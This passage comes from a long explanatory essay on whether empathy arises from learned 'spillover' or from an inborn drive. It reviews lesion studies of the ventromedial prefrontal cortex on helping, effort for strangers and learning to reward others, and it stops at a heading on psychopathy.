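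Barnett also emphasises how little most people will give up for distant strangers. Any theory of concern must explain this limit as well as people's generosity. If concern is a value learned mainly from family and neighbours, we would expect such a limit.

### What could protect the spillover?

Byrnes first raised his objection with Millidge in 2023, using chocolate as the example. Seeing someone else eat chocolate might lead a brain to expect a reward, but no chocolate arrives, so the brain should learn to stop expecting one. Millidge replied that this often happens, and that people lose a good deal of empathy with age and repeated exposure. Doctors may be an example, since Heyes cites a study in which their brains responded less than other people's to pictures of pain, with the difference present only 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

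Millidge suggests that where empathy survives, some other mechanism, learned or inborn, detects the spillover and supplies a real reward or punishment. This could produce shared happiness for a friend and spite for an enemy, as in Byrnes's circuit. On this view, the spillover came first, and evolution has strengthened it in some relationships, such as parenthood, and suppressed it in others.

Millidge illustrates suppression with a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups initially responded to suffering on either side, but then the response to the other side weakened and the response to their own side grew. Millidge concludes that the later stage must be learned, because evolution couldn't have built in knowledge of who would belong to which group. But the early response could have come from an inborn drive as easily as from spillover.

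Wincing may not need a protective mechanism, because needless winces do so little harm. Byrnes gives the example of a flash at the edge of someone's vision that has a 2% chance of coming before a blow to the stomach. Tensing up fifty times is worthwhile to be ready for one real blow, so the brain should be slow to unlearn the reaction. An adult may therefore go on wincing at other people's injuries for life. Giving away food or money by mistake is a much greater loss, so the brain should learn from those errors.

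A little spillover might also persist because removing all of it would do more harm than good. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* (Mafessoni and Lachmann, 2019) models animals that predict what others will do by running their own decision circuits. The observer risks carrying out the predicted action too, for example by panicking at a threat that concerns only the other animal. Inhibition prevents this, but too much makes the predictions less accurate or blocks actions that the observer needs.

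In their examples, selection led to a compromise in which observers accidentally copied the other animal in 0.5–2% of interactions, even though copying was harmful. When the animals were relatives, copying could also benefit their shared genes, and selection could increase it if the benefit was large enough relative to the harm. This supports Millidge's idea that evolution made use of an accident. But the model tracks how inhibition changes over generations, whereas Byrnes objects that each brain would correct the mistake within its lifetime.

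### How much of the disagreement is left?

*Against empathy-by-default* makes an exception for an evolved mechanism that prevents the correction. Byrnes doesn't object to that idea in principle, but he wants to know how the mechanism works. He also accepts that thoughts about oneself and others permanently share some cells. Once such a mechanism is allowed, he and Millidge agree on most of the ingredients and disagree mainly about what would happen without it. Millidge expects at least some basic concern to appear by default, while Byrnes expects it to disappear almost at once.

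If the mechanism is inborn and works specifically on responses to other people's feelings, it is a dedicated circuit for concern, and Millidge's theory is a version of the dedicated-drive account. The theory remains a rival only if the mechanism is learned, and then something must reward the brain for keeping it.

An inborn drive still differs from an inborn guard, because the drive supplies a reward while the guard only stops the brain from unlearning what has spilled over from a person's own experience. Someone who had never felt pain would have no dislike of their own pain to extend to others, so a guard would have nothing to preserve, but an inborn drive could still make them respond to a pained face.

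*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) tested people born with almost no ability to feel pain. They rated the pain of injuries described in words much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the injured person showed no visible or audible reaction, they gave lower ratings and felt less distress than other people. Personal experience of pain seems to matter when the injury is the only clue, as spillover would predict. Their normal judgements of faces must have another source, but the face test measured only whether they recognised pain and can't show whether they cared about it.

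Experiments that temporarily dull healthy people's own pain have had mixed results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that dulling people's pain through hypnosis also weakened their brain responses to other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers used a fake painkilling gel to make 45 people's right hands less sensitive to pain. They felt no less empathy for injured right hands in pictures than for injured left hands. Neither result is strong evidence against either account, because an hour of numbness doesn't erase what someone has learned about injuries over a lifetime.

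### What should happen when one part fails?

Patients offer a more direct test. The model below is the author's illustration of what each account predicts for them, and its numbers are arbitrary. Suppose an inborn drive gives a person a reward of 0.5 whenever someone else benefits. The learned value of helping then settles at 0.5, and the person helps whenever that value is greater than what they lose by helping.

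**An adult loses the drive.** The old value remains, so the person keeps helping at first. But helping no longer brings any reward, so at a learning rate of 0.1 its value falls to about 0.06 after twenty outcomes. Favours with a penalty of 0.3 stop after five outcomes, and those with a penalty of 0.1 after sixteen. The decline should depend on how many outcomes the patient has experienced, not on the time since the injury.

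**If an adult loses the store of learned values,** helping stops at once, even when the drive still works, because the patient no longer sees the act as worth the sacrifice. Helping may recover later if another part of the brain can learn values.

**If the drive is missing from birth**, the child never develops a lasting value for helping. Some early spillover might appear, but it would fade, as in Byrnes's argument. The child could still learn to value food, money and praise, and to help in order to get them.

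**The drive is unusually strong.** If the reward doubles to 1, the value of helping rises from 0.5 to 0.94 after twenty outcomes. The person wants other people's happiness more. But the drive carries no information about whom to trust or what kind of help would work, so the person's judgement doesn't improve.

The same equation also applies to the general-learning account. If a person has no drive, but other people's good fortune brings them a benefit worth 1 on half of all occasions, the average reward is again 0.5. A healthy adult would therefore be about equally helpful on either account, and the two accounts make different predictions only when something changes.

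| What changes | Dedicated-drive account | General-learning account | Would the finding fit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult loses the proposed drive but can still learn | Helping fades with experience, costly favours first | Helping continues as long as it still pays | No, if helping still pays as it did before |
| An adult loses the store of learned values | Helping stops at once | Helping stops at once | Yes |
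| An adult can no longer learn new values | Old concern remains, but the patient is slow to value new people | The same | Yes |
| The proposed drive is missing from birth | Lasting concern for others' own sake never forms | Concern develops normally | No, if general learning is normal |
| The pull towards people is unusually strong from birth | Stronger concern, if the drive responds to others' welfare; no better judgement | People become more valuable as company; no better judgement | Yes, unless the person also makes sacrifices that bring no company or other benefit |
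| An adult stops helping others but still works normally for personal reward | Possible if the drive or the values attached to others are lost | Possible if the brain stores values for self and others separately | Yes, but it counts against simple spillover |

A patient who still works for personal reward but no longer helps others, as in the last row, hasn't necessarily lost a special circuit for caring. If people can learn separate values for their own tofu and Ahmed's, an injury might destroy one set of values and spare the other, wherever those values came from. The finding would be a problem only for the simplest version of spillover, in which the value of someone else's benefit is always a fixed share of the value of one's own, so one can't fall while the other stays the same. If that share is 0.6, an injury that halves the value of a patient's own benefit from 1 to 0.5 should reduce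 the value of other people's from 0.6 to 0.3.

A gradual decline in helping can also be misleading. People with brain injuries often lose their jobs and friends, and kindness may then bring them fewer benefits than before. On the general-learning account, they would gradually learn to help less even though they had lost no drive. Comparing them with lesion controls guards against this mistake only if the controls' injuries have disrupted their lives just as much.

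The available patients also match the most informative rows poorly. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex probably comes closest to removing learned values, while frontotemporal dementia can damage several parts of the system at once. People with Williams syndrome may have an unusually strong drive from birth, but it may only be a drive for company. If Byrnes is right that social drives depend on the hypothalamus, the best test would be to study patients with damage only to the relevant cells there, but nobody yet knows which cells those are.

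The two sides disagree about whether psychopathy shows what happens when a drive is missing from birth. Byrnes thinks a small fraction of people lack the usual inborn motivation to do what those they respect would approve of. Millidge points out that people with psychopathy also tend to have blunted emotions, take excessive risks and learn poorly from punishment, which suggests a general problem with learning from reward. The commenter who proposed the dependent-child theory adds that many grew up with abuse, in homes where kindness went unrewarded. A fair test would need people who had lacked concern since early childhood despite a caring home, and who learned normally from their own rewards and punishments.

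## Does damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make people less willing to help?

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He could still move, speak and remember normally, but his doctor wrote that he now swore freely and showed "but little deference for his fellows". More than a century later, surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath the frontal lobes of a patient known as EVR. Until then he had been a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Afterwards he ignored his family's warnings, put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt. Neurologists called such changes "acquired sociopathy" and began to suspect that people need the vmPFC to care about others.

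Both men also had trouble judging the value of things that had nothing to do with other people, as Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) note in *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on such patients. According to his doctor, Gage would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed. EVR could spend hours comparing restaurants, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not choose. Their bad treatment of other people may therefore have been part of a broader difficulty in judging what things are worth.

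### Small studies of generosity, guilt and sacrifice

Researchers next tried to measure concern for others with games played for money. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with a partner, who must accept the split. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Krajbich and colleagues (2009) used both games in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, along with the ultimatum game, in which the partner can reject the split, leaving both players with nothing.

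The six patients with vmPFC damage gave away less than other people and were less trustworthy. The researchers fitted a model with one number for envy, the dislike of having less than a partner, and another for guilt, the dislike of having more. The patients were unusually insensitive to guilt. Their choices were no more random than other people's, and they predicted other players' behaviour normally, so they seem to have understood the games.

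Moral dilemmas produced a more ambiguous result. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, asked six patients about imaginary cases such as pushing one person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five. In dilemmas that involved such direct harm, the patients' odds of approving were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of lesion controls. (The odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no".)

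The difference came entirely from the hard cases. When nearly everyone else said no, such as to abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients always said no too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, but lacked the emotional reaction that makes other people hesitate to kill when those rules conflict. The dilemmas are a poor measure of prosocial motivation, because someone who would sacrifice one person to save five is hardly indifferent to others, and answering a question doesn't require giving anything up.

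Another experiment came closer to everyday helping. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018) had eight patients overhear two men through an intercom before playing the ultimatum game against each. One man chatted about ordinary things such as playing cards, and the other talked about the anniversary of his son's death. Both voices were recordings of actors. In each of 20 rounds, the participant decided how much of $10 to offer.

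All 16 people in the comparison groups offered the grieving man more in total, by between $2 and $24. Four of the eight patients offered him less, two offered about the same and two offered more. Yet seven of the eight wrote afterwards that they had felt sad, sorry or sympathetic, or described the man as sad. One mentioned "compassion for what he is experiencing". The patients could recognise and describe his suffering, but most of them didn't offer more money to ease it.

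It is less clear what they felt. Their self-rated empathy rose about half as much as other people's, but with groups of eight, that difference could easily be due to chance. They also always heard the grieving man second, so boredom or a change of strategy might have affected their offers, although the comparison groups heard the men in the same order.

### Why the small studies disagreed

Some patients with similar injuries appear more generous than other people. Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino (2013), in *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, gave ten patients an average of €9 to invest. When the trustee was a person, the patients sent €5.8, compared with €3.9 for healthy people and €3.7 for people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients expected no better return than the other two groups did.

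Two further conditions make generosity an unlikely explanation. When a computer chose the repayment at random, the patients sent €5.5, almost the same amount as when a person chose it, while the other groups sent more than they had sent to a person. And when the patients were the trustees, they returned €4.10 on average, while healthy people returned €5.72. Moretto and colleagues conclude that most people dislike being betrayed more than losing an ordinary bet, and that the patients lacked this extra aversion.

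That might also explain a finding about cooperation within groups. Quartz reported that people in groups of four received $8 in each of 20 rounds and chose whether to keep it or share it with the group. Overall, they shared it 38.5% of the time. According to Messimeris and colleagues, patients with vmPFC damage were more likely to cooperate, while patients with damage to the upper, outer part of the frontal lobe were less likely to. In games of this type, the experimenter multiplies the shared money, so part of each contribution comes back to the giver, and the main risk is that others will keep theirs. Someone who doesn't worry about being exploited will contribute more without caring more about the group. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, though, and the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that vmPFC damage simply makes people selfish.

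Studies of the ultimatum game conflict more directly. Early studies found that patients rejected unfair offers unusually often, even though this cost them money. A later one found this only when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, not when the cash was in front of them. Another found that patients accepted more unfair offers than other people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the early ultimatum results suggest patients have too much emotion, while their responses to moral dilemmas suggest they have too little, and that only the games had real consequences.

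With only six or eight patients, one or two unusual people can change a group's average, and there are too few injuries for lesion mapping. Many patients have damage on one side only, and the intact side may compensate. Even in a large dictator-game study, giving to the partner would reduce the patient's own money, so a patient who keeps more may care less about the partner or may want money more.

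### Squeezing a handle for a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants exert physical effort to earn money. From a database of 453 neurological patients, they recruited 25 with vmPFC damage and, as controls, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain. Each person first squeezed a handle as hard as possible so that the researchers could adjust the task to that person's strength.

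On each of 150 trials, participants had four seconds to choose between resting for 1 credit and working for 2 to 10 credits. Working meant squeezing at 30–70% of their maximum for at least one second out of three, and they earned nothing if they fell short. The credits went to the participant on half the trials and to a stranger on the other half. Participants had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving round a door. They believed that their credits could earn the stranger up to £5, and that the stranger wouldn't know what they had done. They therefore had no reason to expect thanks or a returned favour, though they may still have wanted to look generous to the researchers. The stranger was actually a member of the research team, but no participant reported any doubts.

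Everyone worked less for the stranger than for themselves, and the gap was wider in the patients with vmPFC damage. Their odds of choosing to work for the stranger were 0.33 times those of healthy people and 0.23 times those of lesion controls. For example, if healthy people accepted 80% of these offers, the patients would accept about 57%. When the credits were for themselves, the patients were about as likely to choose to work as healthy people and lesion controls (odds ratios of 0.91 and 1.01).

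A result near 1 can mean that two groups are alike or that the study was too small to tell them apart. The researchers therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for no difference. For choosing to work for oneself, the factors were just above that threshold, at 3.57 against healthy people and 3.13 against lesion controls. The large standard errors also imply that the patients' true odds of working for themselves could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.7 times those of healthy people. The study found no sign that work for oneself had changed, but it could have missed a moderate change.

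Some patients agreed to help and then didn't squeeze hard enough. Those with vmPFC damage reached the required force on 95% of the trials when working for themselves, but on only 87% when working for the stranger. Healthy people managed about 97% for both. A failed attempt left the stranger worse off than if the patient had rested, because resting earned the stranger 1 credit. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality". The failed attempts are weaker evidence than the patients' choices about whether to help, because the gap in force between self and stranger was significantly wider than in healthy people but not significantly wider than in lesion controls.

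### How effort reduces the value of a reward

The researchers also fitted a model to the choices, to estimate how much effort reduced the value of a reward for each participant. In simplified form it is

V = R − K × E²

where R is the number of credits on offer and E is the effort level, from 2 (30% of maximum grip) to 6 (70%). Squaring E makes each extra step of effort cost more than the one before. K measures how strongly the person discounts rewards for effort, and a higher K means less willingness to work.

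A person might be offered 6 credits for effort at level 5, or 1 credit for resting. If K is 0.1, the effort lowers the offer's value by 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 credits, to 3.5, so the offer is better than resting. If K is 0.218, the effort lowers the value by 5.45 credits, to 0.55, so resting is better.

Lockwood and colleagues compared 12 versions of the model. The best one, which squared the effort and gave each person one K value for themselves and another for the stranger, accounted for 87% of the variation in choices. It also estimated how consistently people chose the more valuable option. The groups didn't differ in consistency, so the patients weren't just choosing carelessly.

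The patients' K for the stranger was 2.18 times that of lesion controls, but their K for themselves was almost the same as the controls'. The table compares the groups on all three measures. A value of 1 means no difference, and for K, unlike the other two measures, a higher value means less willingness to work.

| Measure | vmPFC patients compared with | Working for the stranger | Working for themselves | Bayes factor for no difference in work for themselves |
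|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits earned (ratio) | Healthy people | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| Credits earned (ratio) | Lesion controls | 0.76 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| Choosing work (odds ratio) | Healthy people | 0.33 | 0.91 | 3.57 |
| Choosing work (odds ratio) | Lesion controls | 0.23 | 1.01 | 3.13 |
| Discounting for effort, K (ratio) | Lesion controls | 2.18 | 1.02 | 3.16 |

The patients' choices depended less on effort than healthy people's did, whether they were working for themselves or for the stranger, which doesn't fit a purely social explanation. Across both kinds of trial, healthy people accepted 92% of the easiest offers and 64% of the hardest, while the patients accepted 81% and 63%. The difference came mostly from the patients turning down more of the easy work, so the term "reduced sensitivity to effort" can misleadingly suggest that they minded effort less.

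This also fits the model poorly, because someone with a high K should refuse mainly the hardest offers. The patients' choices for the stranger should therefore have depended more on effort, but they depended less. A single discounting number probably doesn't capture everything that had changed. The lesion controls fell between the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either, so brain damage in general may explain some of the flattening.

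### Opposite effects of neighbouring injuries

The lesion maps suggest that helping depends on the exact location of the injury. Among the 45 patients in the mapping analysis, those with damage to the inner wall of the vmPFC tended to show a larger gap between work for themselves and work for the stranger. The damage linked to this gap was in area 14 and in area 25, the lowest part of the anterior cingulate. Patients with damage there worked less for the stranger and more for themselves. The total size of the injury didn't predict helping.

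The researchers then mapped the damage in the 25 vmPFC patients alone. Within this group, damage farther to the side, in area 13, was associated with relatively more helping. Patients with this damage discounted the stranger's rewards less, and their own rewards more, than the other vmPFC patients did.

If both findings hold, an average for "vmPFC damage" combines injuries that have opposite effects, which could explain some of the disagreement among the small studies. But the two maps aren't independent. vmPFC patients without damage at the side are more likely to have damage on the inner wall, so patients with side damage may look generous only because they are being compared with an unusually ungenerous group. Lockwood and colleagues don't claim a sharp boundary, because the borders between these areas vary from person to person.

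Damage to parts of both areas also made patients respond less to the size of the reward. So the tissue linked to helping overlaps with tissue people use to judge rewards in general.

### Does helping a stranger simply have less value to lose?

Even healthy people are less motivated to help a stranger than to help themselves, so a general loss of motivation might stop them helping strangers first. Suppose a task is worth 6 to someone when it pays them and 2 when it pays a stranger, while resting is worth 1. If an injury lowers both task values by 1.5, to 4.5 and 0.5, the person will still work for themselves but will rest rather than work for the stranger.

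The wide range of offers partly guards against this problem. Some were barely worth taking even when participants kept the credits, so a general loss of motivation should have changed some choices about their own rewards too, though how much would depend on the kind of loss.

The injury is unlikely to have reduced the value of every credit by the same proportion. In the model, halving the value of a credit has the same effect on the choice between work and rest as doubling K, so a proportional loss should have raised K by the same proportion for both recipients. But K roughly doubled when the credits went to the stranger and hardly changed when they went to the patients themselves (p = 0.002 for the difference between recipients).

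A loss of a fixed amount is harder to rule out. Suppose a healthy person values their own credit at 1 and a stranger's at 0.5, and an injury takes 0.27 off both. The stranger's credit falls to 0.23, so K for the stranger rises about 2.2 times, as it did in the patients. The person's own credit falls to 0.73, so K for themselves rises 1.37 times. The patients' figure was 1.02, but given its standard error, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 2. An injury with no special effect on concern for others could therefore have produced these results.

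Two other findings count against a general loss of motivation. It should make people refuse the hardest offers first, since those were barely worth accepting, but the patients mainly refused easy ones. Patients with damage on the inner wall also worked more for themselves, which a general loss of motivation would not cause. This second finding needs some caution, because the researchers had picked out those areas for a large gap between work done for oneself and work done for a stranger. An area was more likely to qualify if chance had raised the first or lowered the second, so examining each separately afterwards tends to exaggerate both effects.

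A better test would offer patients a weak reward of their own, such as money paid a month later, and adjust it until healthy people worked as hard for it as for a stranger. If patients with vmPFC damage gave up on both, they would have trouble acting on weak motives in general. If they gave up only when working for the stranger, the "less to lose" objection would fail.

Even then, the result wouldn't show that a circuit for caring had evolved. Messimeris and colleagues describe two ways the brain might value benefits to other people. The same cells in the vmPFC might put every kind of reward on a common scale, using information from other regions. Or separate cells, in the vmPFC or elsewhere, might deal only with social rewards. Researchers recording from single cells in monkeys and people have begun to find some that respond selectively to social rewards. But experience could produce such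 specialised cells, as learning to read does in the visual word form area.

The findings are evidence against the fixed-share version of Millidge's spillover, which predicts that if the damage doubled K for the stranger, it also doubled K for the patients themselves.

### What would the loss tell us about a drive located elsewhere?

If Byrnes is right that the vmPFC belongs to the part of the brain that learns, patients with damage there have lost either learned values or a route by which thoughts about other people reach the inborn circuits.

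Koenigs and colleagues note that the vmPFC sends fibres to the brainstem and other deep regions that produce the body's emotional responses, so such a route is anatomically possible. All six of their patients had abnormally weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, including scenes of disaster and mutilation, while the ten lesion controls who took the same test all responded normally. But in other experiments that Messimeris and colleagues review, patients with vmPFC damage enjoyed winning money and had normal bodily reactions to it. The weak responses to the pictures therefore don't seem to reflect a complete loss of feeling.

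If an inborn drive survives the injury but loses its input from the vmPFC, it should still respond to signals that reach it some other way. A patient might ignore an anonymous stranger but be moved by a child crying in the same room. Lockwood and colleagues could not have tested this with their set-up. An inborn detector of faces and voices would get almost nothing from a gloved hand and a name on a screen, and for the rest of the session participants could only think about the stranger. The results are therefore much better evidence of how people value an abstract beneficiary than of how they respond to someone in front of them.

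Beadle and colleagues' experiment used a less abstract recipient, a grieving man whose voice participants heard for four and a half minutes. Most of the patients still didn't offer him more. The dedicated-drive account could explain this if his voice triggered the drive, prompting the patients' sympathetic comments, but the drive no longer influenced their offers without the vmPFC. The general-learning account could explain it if the patients no longer valued other people's welfare as they once had, and remembered only what to say to someone who is grieving.

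## Does the damage remove concern for others, or the ability to learn it?

In the handle-squeezing experiment, the screen showed how many credits the stranger would get and how much effort earning them would take, so the patients had nothing to learn. In everyday life, people find out by trial and error what cheers a friend up, or whether a colleague welcomes advice. A person who cared a lot about others but learned poorly from their reactions would not be much help to them. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of learning in 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 lesion controls and 124 healthy people.

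This study seems to have drawn its patients from the same database as Lockwood and colleagues, so the two studies probably share many patients and aren't independent. Participants again saw only the stranger's gloved hand, waving round a door.

### Playing for oneself, a stranger or no one

In each block of 16 trials, participants chose between two unfamiliar symbols. One gave 100 points 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, and participants had to work out which was which. The points added to their own bonus in some blocks, added to the stranger's in others, and were worth nothing in the rest. The blocks with worthless points measure how well a person learns the odds when nobody benefits.

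When playing for the stranger, the patients chose the better symbol 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the data fit guessing and slight learning about equally well (p = 0.057, Bayes factor close to 1). The table compares each group's odds of choosing correctly for different recipients. A value below 1 means the group did worse for the first recipient than for the second.

| Recipients compared | vmPFC patients | Healthy people | Lesion controls | Did the patients' pattern differ from both other groups'? |
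|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger and no one | 0.78 | 1.03 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Stranger and self | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.92 | No, from neither |
| Self and no one | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.27 | Yes |

So the patients' accuracy for the stranger was unusually low compared with their accuracy for no one, but not compared with that for themselves. Their odds of choosing correctly were about half those of healthy people, both for the stranger (odds ratio 0.49) and for themselves (0.53). According to the supplement by Gueguen and Cutler (2025), the patients didn't differ significantly from the lesion controls for any single recipient.

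The patients were less accurate when earning points for the stranger than for no one. Indifference to the stranger would not explain this by itself, because someone who doesn't care would find the points worthless in both cases and should be equally accurate. Thinking about another person may have distracted the patients, but the study didn't test that.

Both control groups learned better when they were playing for their own money than when the points were worthless, but the patients did not. Gueguen and colleagues suggest that the damage may have removed a general bias towards real rewards over hypothetical ones, which would mean that part of the change had nothing to do with other people.

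### Learning from good and bad surprises

To see how people learned, the researchers fitted a version of the update rule with two learning rates. The symbol's value changes by α₊(r − V) if an outcome is at least as good as expected, and by α₋(r − V) if it is worse. Suppose a symbol has a value of 0.5, a win counts as 1 and a blank as 0, α₊ is 0.4 and α₋ is 0.2. A win raises the value to 0.7, and a blank on the next trial lowers it to 0.56.

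The model then turns the two values into a choice. The probability of choosing symbol A over symbol B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)/β))

where β measures how random the choices are. If A is worth 0.5 more than B, the person chooses A 88% of the time when β is 0.25 but only 73% of the time when β is 0.5.

The best of 13 models for all three groups had separate learning rates for each recipient and each kind of surprise, but a single β. If a stranger's win simply felt half as good to the patients as a win for no one, the difference in value between the two symbols would halve, and choices for the stranger would look more random, exactly as if β had doubled. But models with a separate β for each recipient described the patients' choices less well, after a penalty for their extra parameters. This is some evidence that the patients learned differently rather than only caring less about the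 stranger's reward, although the separate learning rates may have absorbed part of any loss of caring.

The regression results that Gueguen and Cutler list in the supplement imply roughly these average learning rates:

| Outcome | Group | For the stranger | For themselves | For no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as expected or better | vmPFC patients | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| | Healthy people | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
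| | Lesion controls | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Worse than expected | vmPFC patients | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| | Healthy people | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| | Lesion controls | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

After good outcomes, the patients' values changed less for the stranger than for no one. Healthy people showed the opposite pattern, and lesion controls showed no clear difference. When a symbol led to a bad outcome, the patients reacted more strongly if the outcome was for the stranger than if it was for themselves. Neither control group showed a significant difference between the two.

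The patients' learning rate for the stranger's wins was higher than healthy people's and about the same as the lesion controls'. It was low only compared with their own rate for worthless points, which was nearly double that of healthy people. A high rate is not an advantage in this task, because the worse symbol still wins a quarter of the time. At a rate of 0.6, one lucky win would raise its estimated value from 0.25 to 0.7, almost level with the better symbol. The damage seems to have disturbed learning in general, in ways that differed depending on who benefited.

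### Where the damage mattered

Lesion mapping in all 49 patients linked part of this pattern to the subgenual anterior cingulate, the lowest part of that region. Patients with damage there learned less from good outcomes for the stranger, relative to good outcomes for no one and for themselves. An exploratory check also found a lower learning rate for the stranger without these comparisons, but it did not correct for the number of brain locations tested.

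An earlier brain-scanning study of healthy people found that activity in the same area tracked prediction errors when another person benefited, but not when the participant or no one did. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement on this area is the best evidence in the brain-damage study for something specifically social.

The researchers also report that the gyral part of the anterior cingulate, the ridge just above the fibres that join the hemispheres, plays a role in the patients' stronger reaction to the stranger's bad outcomes. The human evidence for this is very weak, because it rests on a single voxel, mirrored on both sides of the brain, with a p-value at the very edge of the threshold. Research on monkeys gives better support. Some cells in this ridge respond only to rewards for others, and monkeys with damage to the anterior cingulate could not learn to reward another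 monkey rather than no one.

The effects of damage to area 13, farther to the side, are harder to interpret. Among the vmPFC patients, damage there was associated with relatively more helping in the effort experiment. In the learning experiment, it was associated with learning less from the stranger's good outcomes than from one's own. Willingness to help and the ability to learn how may depend on different tissue, but bleeding tends to damage neighbouring areas together, so it is difficult to attribute either effect to a single area.

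### What does a normal empathy score mean?

The patients also filled in a questionnaire about how readily they share and understand other people's feelings. They averaged 31.2 for sharing, compared with 32.7 for healthy people and 34.0 for lesion controls. The averages for understanding were 56.5, 58.5 and 57.5, in the same order. None of these differences was significant.

The questionnaire doesn't measure prosocial motivation, because agreeing that other people's sadness is upsetting takes no effort. It therefore can't show whether the patients still cared as much as ever and had trouble only with learning. Patients may also describe the character they remember having before the injury. All the injuries were at least two years old, but the patients had decades of earlier life to draw on, and anyone whose injury had dulled their reactions might not notice the change. Ratings from relatives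 would be more informative, since complaints about patients' social behaviour often come from the people who look after them.

### Damage in early childhood

Children with early brain damage have no such store of experience and must use the damaged brain to learn about other people. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) describes seven people whose prefrontal damage occurred in the months before birth or by the age of five. Six had severe social problems, and none of the three adults could live independently. In a comparison group of seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain, three had mild social problems and none had severe ones. Low intelligence doesn't explain the difference, since most of the prefrontal group had average IQs.

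Two of the adults had grown up in stable homes, with college-educated parents and well-adjusted siblings. The woman, who had been run over in her second year, stole from her family, abused people verbally and physically, and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man, who had a tumour removed at three months, lied often, threatened people and neglected his child. Neither showed guilt or remorse. People injured as adults can also behave badly, but they rarely steal or attack anyone, and they usually harm themselves more than anyone else.

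These two differed even more from patients injured as adults in their moral knowledge. When given moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a typical ten-year-old does. Patients injured as adults can usually still explain what is right and why, at least in a laboratory.

The two patients also had trouble with decisions that didn't involve other people. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at once but lost money over time, and they never developed the slight sweating that most people show before a risky choice. From the age of three, the woman responded little to punishment. Punishment also had little effect on J.P., whom Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described in 1948 and who was missing most or all of his right frontal lobe. By the age of two or three he was wandering more than a mile from home, and whippings didn't stop him. Anderson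 and colleagues think that the prefrontal cortex links actions to the feelings that followed them in the past, and that early damage disrupts learning right from wrong along with other learning from reward and punishment.

One girl, who had surgery on the right side of her brain at five, did much better than the others. She got on well at school and in other social settings, apart from occasional aggression and threats towards her siblings. Yet scans showed that she had lost at least three-quarters of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on that side, more than anyone else in the group. Three of the six people with severe problems had no visible vmPFC damage. The findings therefore concern the prefrontal cortex broadly rather than the vmPFC in particular.

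Anderson and colleagues suggest that the left side may matter more for social behaviour in girls and women, and the right side in boys and men. This is speculation, because the study included only one such girl. She was also just nine at her latest assessment, and some other patients' problems became worse in adolescence.

### Why would earlier damage be worse?

*UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (University of Iowa, 2014) describes a later study in which Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues asked people about 50 imaginary situations. In some, such as deciding whether to harm an annoying boss, self-interest conflicted with a moral rule. Patients whose vmPFC was damaged before the age of five approved of selfish acts most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Patients injured as adults, like healthy people, rarely approved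 of them.

The patients with early damage showed concern for others in some of their answers. They usually approved of acts such as lying to save people from physical harm, when helping didn't conflict with their own interests. The researchers conclude that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own. They think a child who grabs a toy normally learns from the other child's reaction, and perhaps a parent's, that selfish acts feel bad, and that the vmPFC makes this learning possible. Once someone has learned this, later damage to the region doesn't remove it.

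This fits the idea that an adult who loses the ability to learn new values can keep old ones. The adult patients could still give the right answers, but answering a question about an imaginary boss takes no effort. In the effort experiment, where being kind did take effort, patients with the same kind of damage chose it less often. Adults with this damage may keep their moral rules but lose some of the motivation to follow them.

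Children often recover better from brain damage than adults do, but the reverse seems to be true of damage to the vmPFC. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, a report on a patient known as B.W., offers two explanations. People injured later may compensate by drawing on experience gained with an intact brain. Alternatively, distant regions may need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally, so that a small early injury alters much of the brain. In that case, we would learn less from childhood injuries about what the vmPFC itself does.

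### How far does the likeness to psychopathy go?

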